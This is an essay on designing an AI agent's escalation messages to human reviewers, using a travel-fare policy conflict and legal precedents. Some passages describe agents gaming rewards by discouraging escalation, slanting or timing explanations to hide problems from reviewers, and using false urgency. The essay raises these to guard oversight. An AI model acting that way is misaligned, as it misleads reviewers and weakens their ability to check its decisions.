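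The original question contained much of the case for surrender. A reader with less time or authority might have considered only whether those eight points were enough. But the Court's version isn't perfectly neutral either. Calling the UK's guarantees general could suggest that they were too broad to settle this man's case. Rewording a question replaces the sender's framing with the reader's, and critics have long complained that the Court sometimes misses the real problem when it does this.

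The Court of Justice can also choose an answer that nobody proposed, which it could not do on a form that offered only "yes" and "no". Germany's Federal Court of Justice once suggested that drug companies could give free samples of medicines to pharmacists as well as doctors. The Court of Justice ruled that only people qualified to prescribe medicines could receive samples of prescription drugs, but that EU law did not prohibit giving pharmacists samples of other medicines.

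Courts in the United States use a similar procedure called certification. A federal court sometimes has to apply a state's law, and that state's highest court has the final word on what the law means. If the meaning is unclear, the federal court can certify the question, which means formally asking the state court to settle it.

The Uniform Certification of Questions of Law Act, a model law for the states, requires the federal court's order to include the question, the relevant facts, and an acknowledgment that the state court may reformulate the question. Some federal courts also say that they don't want their wording to limit the state court's answer.

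An escalation message could include a similar line: "If this is the wrong question, please say what the agent should have asked." In the travel case, the reviewer might reply that the company should first decide whether the trip is worth making. The line is easy to add, but it helps only if the reviewer has time to think of another question. Both sides submit written arguments to state judges and may point out problems with the wording, but a reviewer usually has to notice them alone.

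### When a law clerk recommends an answer

The US Supreme Court receives thousands of requests a year to hear cases and accepts one or two in every hundred. Most of the justices pool their law clerks, usually young lawyers in one-year jobs, to read the requests. Each request goes to one clerk, who writes a memo for all the justices in the pool. The memo summarises the case and the arguments and recommends whether to hear it.

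These memos are more like an agent's escalation message than a European request is, because a busy reader may rely heavily on a single account. But the justices can still read the original papers or ask their own clerks to check the memo. Some justices have also stayed out of the pool and had their own clerks review the petitions, and those clerks might notice something the memo missed.

A high rate of agreement between clerks and justices would be very weak evidence of the memos' influence. If the clerks recommended rejecting every request and the justices never read a memo, the two groups would still agree at least 98% of the time. The few cases in which a clerk recommends a hearing are more informative. Researchers can compare memos with votes in Justice Harry Blackmun's papers, but they can't tell from them how a justice would have voted without the memo.

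Critics of the pool also argue that clerks have a reason to recommend rejection. If the Court takes a case on a clerk's advice and then finds that a technical flaw keeps it from deciding the main question, the mistake is embarrassing and easy to trace. But hardly anyone notices when the Court turns down a case it should have heard.

An agent could develop a similar bias if its developer trained it on complaints. Losing $410 on a cancelled trip is an obvious waste, but an extra $280 for flexibility that nobody used looks like part of an ordinary fare. If managers complained only about the obvious losses, the agent might learn to recommend refundable tickets even when the case for them was weak.

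### What a reviewer doesn't have

A request to the Court of Justice reaches many people who can challenge it. *Tips and recommendations on a preliminary reference* (Klages, 2025) describes the process. A lawyer who specialises in the referring country's law examines the request. The parties, the member states and the European Commission receive copies and have two months to comment. One judge then writes a report on the facts, the law and the main issues, and all the judges and Advocates General meet to decide on the procedure. There may be a hearing and an Advocate General's opinion before the judges deliberate.

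If the national court's account is slanted, a party can therefore tell the Court directly. These other submissions may also affect the result. In *Risking precision*, Schroeder analysed requests that national courts lodged between 1998 and 2011. The Court's chief legal advisers sometimes recommended leaving a legal question open, and the Court was more likely to reject that advice when member states had supported answers that would protect their autonomy and slow European integration. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that the judges considered more than their advisers' recommendations.

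Some of these checks disappear when time is short. The Court has an urgent procedure for certain fields, including child custody and detention. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urgent preliminary ruling procedure and expedited procedure* (2024), the procedure can limit who submits written comments, and in extremely urgent cases the Court can skip the written stage. The national court should also propose an answer in these cases if it can, so its view may carry more weight when fewer people can challenge it. Escalation messages with short deadlines have the same problem.

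The national case is normally paused until the Court answers, so a delay doesn't usually decide the dispute. In the travel case, however, the fare hold ends at 17:00 even if the reviewer hasn't reached a decision.

Despite its resources, the Court depends on the national court for the facts. It can reword a legal question, but it doesn't settle factual disputes in the case. Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar commenting on a case called *NFŠ*, discusses the danger that a referring court might present "an incorrect or biased fact pattern". He discloses that he wrote an expert statement for one of the parties, which may have affected his view. The general problem exists whoever was right in that case, and it's worse for a human reviewer, who may depend on the agent for the policy text and the question as well as the facts.

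The Court can ask the national court to clarify its request. A reviewer can do the same with an agent, which may be able to reply in seconds. That would help if the agent had found a fact but left it out, but not much if the agent had misunderstood the case, because the clarification could repeat the mistake.

A company could also copy the European practice of sending the request to everyone involved. The software could send the travel message to the reviewer, the traveller, HR and Finance at the same time, and show any replies below it. They might not all answer before 16:55, but the traveller could explain where the 40% came from, and Finance could point out a precedence clause the agent had missed.

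## Should the agent state its preferred resolution?

An agent should recommend a resolution only if it gets escalated cases right more often than its reviewers would alone, or if its reviewers are good at spotting its mistakes. Even then, it should wait until the reviewer has formed a view, if there is time. Few companies will have tested whether either condition holds, so most should start with messages that don't favor a resolution. If a conflict has no correct answer, the agent can suggest what to do in that case, but the policy owners should decide which policy prevails.

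### The case for recommending

Every's *Escalation Protocols* (2026) bluntly argues that agents should always recommend a resolution. The company publishes newsletters, advises clients and makes AI software, and the document sets out how its agents should pass decisions to staff. Each escalation must let a person decide in under two minutes. The agent lists the options, including doing nothing, and states which it prefers, because agents may have context that people lack and "hiding the recommendation wastes time".

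This is one company's rule, not an industry standard, and the document is on a personal web page, so it may not be official policy. But older practice often also calls for a recommendation. The hospital format SBAR ends with one, and the EU's Court of Justice asks national courts to propose an answer in urgent cases.

A recommendation saves time only if it lets the reviewer read or think less. A complete neutral message for the travel case takes about two minutes to read, and adding a recommendation makes it longer. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, people who saw a recommendation finished only seconds sooner than people who saw evidence for all three prices. For a routine request, a reviewer can sensibly read only the recommendation and skip the rest. But the agent escalates a policy conflict so that someone will weigh the two policies, and if the reviewer skips the rest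 of the message, nobody does.

The agent may also know the case better than the reviewer, since it has read both documents in full and checked the fares, while the reviewer is new to the case. But the agent can put most of that knowledge into the message as facts, and if the reviewer still lacks something important after reading it, the message is incomplete. The argument for stating a preference is stronger when the agent's judgement comes from hundreds of similar bookings and can't be summarised in a few lines, though even then the reviewer may know things that aren't in any document.

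A third argument is that a stated preference is safer than a hidden one. If the agent favours the $410 ticket but isn't allowed to say so, the preference may still affect its wording. A reviewer who knows about the preference can at least read the agent's case for the other ticket more sceptically. But stating the preference doesn't remove the slanted wording, so both now push the reviewer towards the $410 ticket. A more direct way to deal with the slant is to have separate runs of the model write the two cases before any run picks a ticket.

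Finally, a company has a good reason to record the agent's preference, so it can check the agent's judgment later. If Finance explains what it meant by "lowest available fare", the company can find out whether the agent read the notice correctly. The reviewer doesn't need to see the preference for this. The software can ask the agent which ticket it would choose and hide the answer from the reviewer. Hiding the answer makes it more useful for testing, because it can't influence the reviewer's decision.

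A company that does show recommendations should test whether reviewers check them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. For example, in a practice case with a clear precedence clause, the agent could recommend the wrong ticket, and the company could count how many reviewers noticed. The researchers also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews.

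### The case against

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. An explanation doesn't reliably prevent this, because the explanation can also act as an anchor, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Showing the recommendation after the reviewer has reached an answer removes part of the problem, since they have at least thought about the case once, but they may still abandon a good answer.

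The agent may also make the same mistake the reviewer would have made alone, such as overlooking a precedence clause. Its recommendation then leaves the decision unchanged but makes the reviewer more confident in it and less likely to ring Finance. A recommendation from a second agent built on the same model would have much the same weakness.

The objection I'd expect policy owners to care about most is that recommendations can move decisions about the organisation's rules to the agent.

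A reviewer can overrule the agent in any one case, but if the agent recommends the same resolution every time this conflict comes up, its preference gradually becomes the company's practice. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, similarly warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

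Suppose 40 managers handle trips like this one. Without a recommendation, about half might choose each ticket, and someone would eventually notice that the company treats similar travellers differently. HR and Finance would then have to fix their documents. If the agent always recommended the refundable ticket and most managers agreed, most of the inconsistency would disappear, along with the evidence that the policies conflict. Consistency is good for travellers, but the company can achieve it by openly adopting a rule.

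OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for limiting models' discretion. OpenAI doesn't train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI the judge of very broad moral questions. A travel policy raises a similar problem, though the stakes are far lower. If the documents don't rank flexibility above thrift, an agent that does so may be relying on a preference from its training that nobody at the company chose.

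The objection that a recommendation takes over the reviewer's job doesn't rule out all recommendations, since employees make them to their managers without taking over the managers' jobs. The objection is strongest when existing rules don't resolve the conflict. For example, agents at Every must escalate when two company values conflict and the company's trade-off rules don't clearly settle the matter, but they must still recommend an option "grounded in Every's values". To do so, the agent has to rank the two values itself.

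### How accurate must the agent be?

Suppose a right recommendation raises reviewers' accuracy by *g* percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by *l* points. If the agent is right in a share *q* of the cases it escalates, recommending changes average accuracy by

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*l*

This is above zero only when

*q* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, *g* was 5.1 and *l* was 8.7, so the threshold is 8.7 ÷ (5.1 + 8.7), or about 63%.

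The rule has a simpler meaning if reviewers are equally willing to adopt right and wrong recommendations. Let *s* be the share of reviewers who switch to the agent's answer when they would otherwise have disagreed with it, and *u* the reviewers' accuracy without help on the same cases. For conflicts with two possible answers, the change in accuracy is then

*s*(*q* − *u*)

So recommending helps only if the agent is right more often than the reviewers. The size of *s* affects only how much the recommendation helps or harms. Two results fit this. With the photographs, people working alone did better than the model, and seeing its answers made them worse. With the puzzles Shaw and Nave used, people working alone did slightly worse than the chatbot, and access to it helped a little.

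A recommendation can help even when the agent is less accurate than the reviewer, if the reviewer can spot bad recommendations. Suppose reviewers working alone are right 70% of the time, whether or not the agent is right, and are half as likely to adopt a wrong recommendation as a right one. The recommendation then improves their decisions if the agent is right more than about 54% of the time. If they adopted right and wrong recommendations equally often, the agent would have to be right more than 70% of the time. Quoting the policy and attaching an objection to the recommendation could therefore help as much as making the agent more accurate, if they help reviewers reject its mistakes.

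A company shouldn't use the 63% figure for policy work. It comes from showing people a model's prediction about a photograph, without reasons or a notice that the model had left the decision to them. An escalation message includes both. People might also have followed a more reliable model more often, which would change both *g* and *l*.

The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agent that is usually right about fares but occasionally recommends disclosing private records could pass the test and still do more harm than good.

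A company can make its own estimate by comparing the agent's recommendations, which reviewers didn't see, with the reviewers' decisions in past cases where the right answer later became clear. It will need many such cases. If the agent was right in 35 of 50 cases and the reviewers in 30, the difference could easily be luck.

The rule doesn't work when no answer was correct beforehand, because every quantity in it is a count of correct decisions. The company can measure how many reviewers switch to the refundable ticket after seeing a recommendation, but it can't tell whether the change is a gain or a loss. Asking reviewers whether they were happy with their decision wouldn't solve the problem, because a persuasive message could make them happy with either ticket.

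A later ruling is useful for judging reviewers' decisions only if it shows what the policy already meant. If Finance produces a memo from March 2026 showing that its notice was never meant to cover uncertain trips, the conflict already had an answer in October. If HR and Finance instead negotiate a new rule in November, it would be unfair to judge October's reviewers by it.

### What do AI developers' rules require?

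The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 says Claude should never create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" or similar methods. It also prohibits manipulation, which it defines as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, and gives false urgency as one example. An agent that wrote "URGENT: approve now" to a reviewer about a fare with two hours left on its hold would break this rule.

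The constitution is less clear about recommendations. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of actively promoting its own views. Claude may also withhold an opinion without being dishonest. But Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone. A neutral message that openly leaves out a recommendation seems compatible with all of this. If the reviewer then asks, "Which would you buy?", the agent should answer or openly decline rather than pretend to find the two cases equally strong.

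Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but not to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. If Claude disagrees with a reasonable decision, it can voice its concerns and should then respect the decision. In one of Anthropic's examples, a business tells Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and not thought about other languages, so without further context, Claude might reply formally in both English and French. The travel agent can't satisfy both requirements this way, because one ticket can't be both the cheapest fare and a refundable one.

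OpenAI also tries to combine neutrality with frankness. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default. They should also clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. That commitment is mainly about serious abuse, which is much worse than a slanted sentence about an air fare.

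OpenAI's models are supposed to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. That chain of command wouldn't settle the travel conflict, because both policies come from the same company.

These rules let a company use either neutral messages or ones that recommend a resolution. They describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always follow them. Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance for models that work as agents.

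### When should the reviewer see the recommendation?

An agent can leave out its recommendation or present it in several ways. The table compares five designs. The last column is a judgement, because experiments have tested only some of these designs, and none on policy conflicts.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | The agent's preference can't anchor the reviewer | A reliable agent's advice goes to waste | Precedent-setting cases and untested agents |
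| Recommendation last | It adds almost no time | The reviewer can skip straight to it | Reversible cases |
| On request | The reviewer can choose to work unaided | A hurried reviewer may always ask | Reversible cases with experienced reviewers |
| After the reviewer's first view | The software records an independent decision | It takes longer, and reviewers may dislike it | Costly cases with time to spare |
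| With the strongest objection | A wrong recommendation is easier to reject | The reviewer still sees the agent's choice first | Urgent cases with a tested agent |

A company can combine some of these, for example by showing a recommendation and its strongest objection after the reviewer's first view.

A wrong recommendation does little damage if the company can easily undo the decision. For example, if an agent has to choose between two hotels and the company can cancel either booking for free until the day before, the agent can save everyone some effort by putting its recommendation at the end of the message.

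Urgent cases are harder because a deadline makes a quick recommendation attractive but leaves the reviewer less able to check it. The agent should first try to get more time, perhaps by asking the airline to extend the hold. If it can't, it should recommend a resolution only if it has done well on similar cases, and it should put the objection next to the recommendation.

A high-stakes decision is worth an extra minute of the reviewer's time. The software can ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the agent's recommendation, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They propose a second human check for actions with serious consequences. That check is more useful if the second reviewer sees neither the agent's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision.

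When a reply will govern later cases, the agent should leave out its recommendation and split the question in two. In the travel case, the reviewer chooses a ticket for today, and HR and Finance decide on the rule when they have time to talk. If the software reused the reply, this urgent decision would also set a precedent, so limiting the reply to this trip makes the decision much easier.

### When the agent gains from one answer

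A reviewer learns less from a recommendation if it also helps the agent meet a target. Suppose there are two tickets, and each is the right choice in half of all cases. An agent with no target recommends the cheaper ticket in 80% of the cases where that ticket is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong, so its recommendations of the cheaper ticket are right 80% of the time.

Suppose the company sets the agent a target for cutting travel costs, and those figures rise to 95% and 60%. When the agent recommends the cheaper ticket, it is right only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, of the time. When it recommends the refundable ticket, it is right 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, of the time. The agent's overall accuracy, 67.5%, does not show this difference. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer should take a recommendation more seriously when it goes against the agent's target.

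An agent can have something to gain even without an explicit target. If the developer rewards it for completed bookings, sending the question to HR and Finance counts as a failure, and the agent may learn to discourage it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could choose or time its explanations to hide a problem.

An existing recommendation for human oversight is that whoever checks an output should not benefit from its approval, and the same principle should apply to agents. If an agent is choosing between tickets and one would help it meet a target, a separate run of the model without that target should write the recommendation, or the message to the reviewer should not include one. The company should also apply the principle to the reviewer, since a manager whose budget pays for the ticket gains from a cheaper fare.

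### The complete travel message

The neutral version could read as follows, with buttons in square brackets.

> Should the company buy a refundable or a non-refundable ticket for this trip? Please reply by 16:55 today. The agent stopped because two policies require different fares and it found no rule on which takes precedence. It has not recommended either ticket.
>
> HR Travel Policy, section 4.2, version 3 (owned by HR, in force since 15 January 2024): "Book a refundable fare when a trip may be cancelled." [Show all of section 4] [Open version 3]
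>
> Finance Notice on Travel Costs, version 1 (owned by Finance, in force since 2 March 2026): "Book the lowest available fare." [Show the whole notice] [Open version 1]
>
> The agent read both documents in full and found no exceptions to these sentences and no definitions of their terms. It searched the HR and Finance policy pages for a precedence rule or an earlier ruling. It did not search email.
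>
> At 14:10 the airline's website listed the refundable ticket at $690 and the non-refundable ticket at $410. If the company cancels, the airline returns the full price of the refundable ticket but no cash for the non-refundable one. The traveller's request gives a 40% chance of cancellation. The agent has not established the basis for that figure, whether the airline gives credit for a cancelled non-refundable ticket, or what either ticket will cost after 17:00.
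>
> The case for the refundable ticket is that the HR rule specifically covers trips that may be cancelled, while the Finance rule covers fares in general. Staff can follow both if "lowest available fare" means the lowest fare of the type HR requires. This case fails if Finance meant to end refundable bookings, and it is weaker if HR applies its rule to every trip.
>
> The case for the non-refundable ticket is that Finance requires the lowest available fare and makes no exception for trips that may be cancelled. Its notice is two years newer, so the company may have changed its approach. This case fails if Finance meant staff to compare only the fares that HR allows.
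>
> The agent has no target for travel spending. It has placed both fares on hold until 17:00 and bought nothing. If nobody replies, it will buy nothing, the hold will end and the traveller will have no ticket. This default is not a recommendation.
>
> Your reply will apply to this trip only. If this is the wrong question, please say what the agent should have asked.
>
> [Buy the refundable ticket] [Buy the non-refundable ticket] [Send to HR and Finance, who may not answer before the hold ends] [Ask for more information] [Something else]

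The recommending version has two stages. Everything between the first paragraph and the buttons is the same, so it appears here as a single line.

> Should the company buy a refundable or a non-refundable ticket for this trip? Please reply by 16:55 today. The agent stopped because two policies require different fares and it found no rule on which takes precedence. It has a recommendation, which you will see after you choose a provisional reply.
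>
> [The same policy text, facts, cases for each ticket, default and limits on the reply]
>
> Choose a provisional reply and give your reason in one line. The agent will not act on it until you confirm it.
>
> [The same five buttons]

After the reviewer answers, the software shows the second stage:

> The agent recommends the refundable ticket for this trip. If HR and Finance later decide that the cheaper fare was right, the company can still cancel this ticket for a full refund. It could not get its cash back on the other one.
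>
> The strongest objection is that Finance requires the lowest available fare and makes no exception for uncertain trips. The cheaper fare may also have risen by the time HR and Finance decide, and if the company keeps this ticket and the trip goes ahead, it will have paid $280 more than it needed to.
>
> The agent would recommend the non-refundable ticket if Finance confirmed that it meant to end refundable bookings. It makes no recommendation about which policy should take precedence in future.
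>
> [Confirm my reply] [Change my reply]

The neutral version ends its first paragraph with a deferral notice, "It has not recommended either ticket," which would be misleading if a recommendation were about to appear. The recommending version instead mentions the recommendation without revealing it, so that the reviewer can answer first. The one-line reason discourages careless first answers.

The recommendation depends on which choice the company can reverse, not on whether HR outranks Finance. Someone could reasonably disagree with it, but it leaves the question about the rules to the two departments and uses only facts from the neutral version. The objection and the condition for changing the recommendation are there to help a reviewer reject it if it is wrong. The final buttons let the reviewer do so before the agent spends any money.

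If there isn't time for two stages, the software should send the neutral version instead.

If a company assigns the two versions at random, the provisional replies should resemble the decisions of reviewers who got the neutral version. If they don't, reviewers may be giving their provisional replies less thought because they know they will see the agent's answer afterward.
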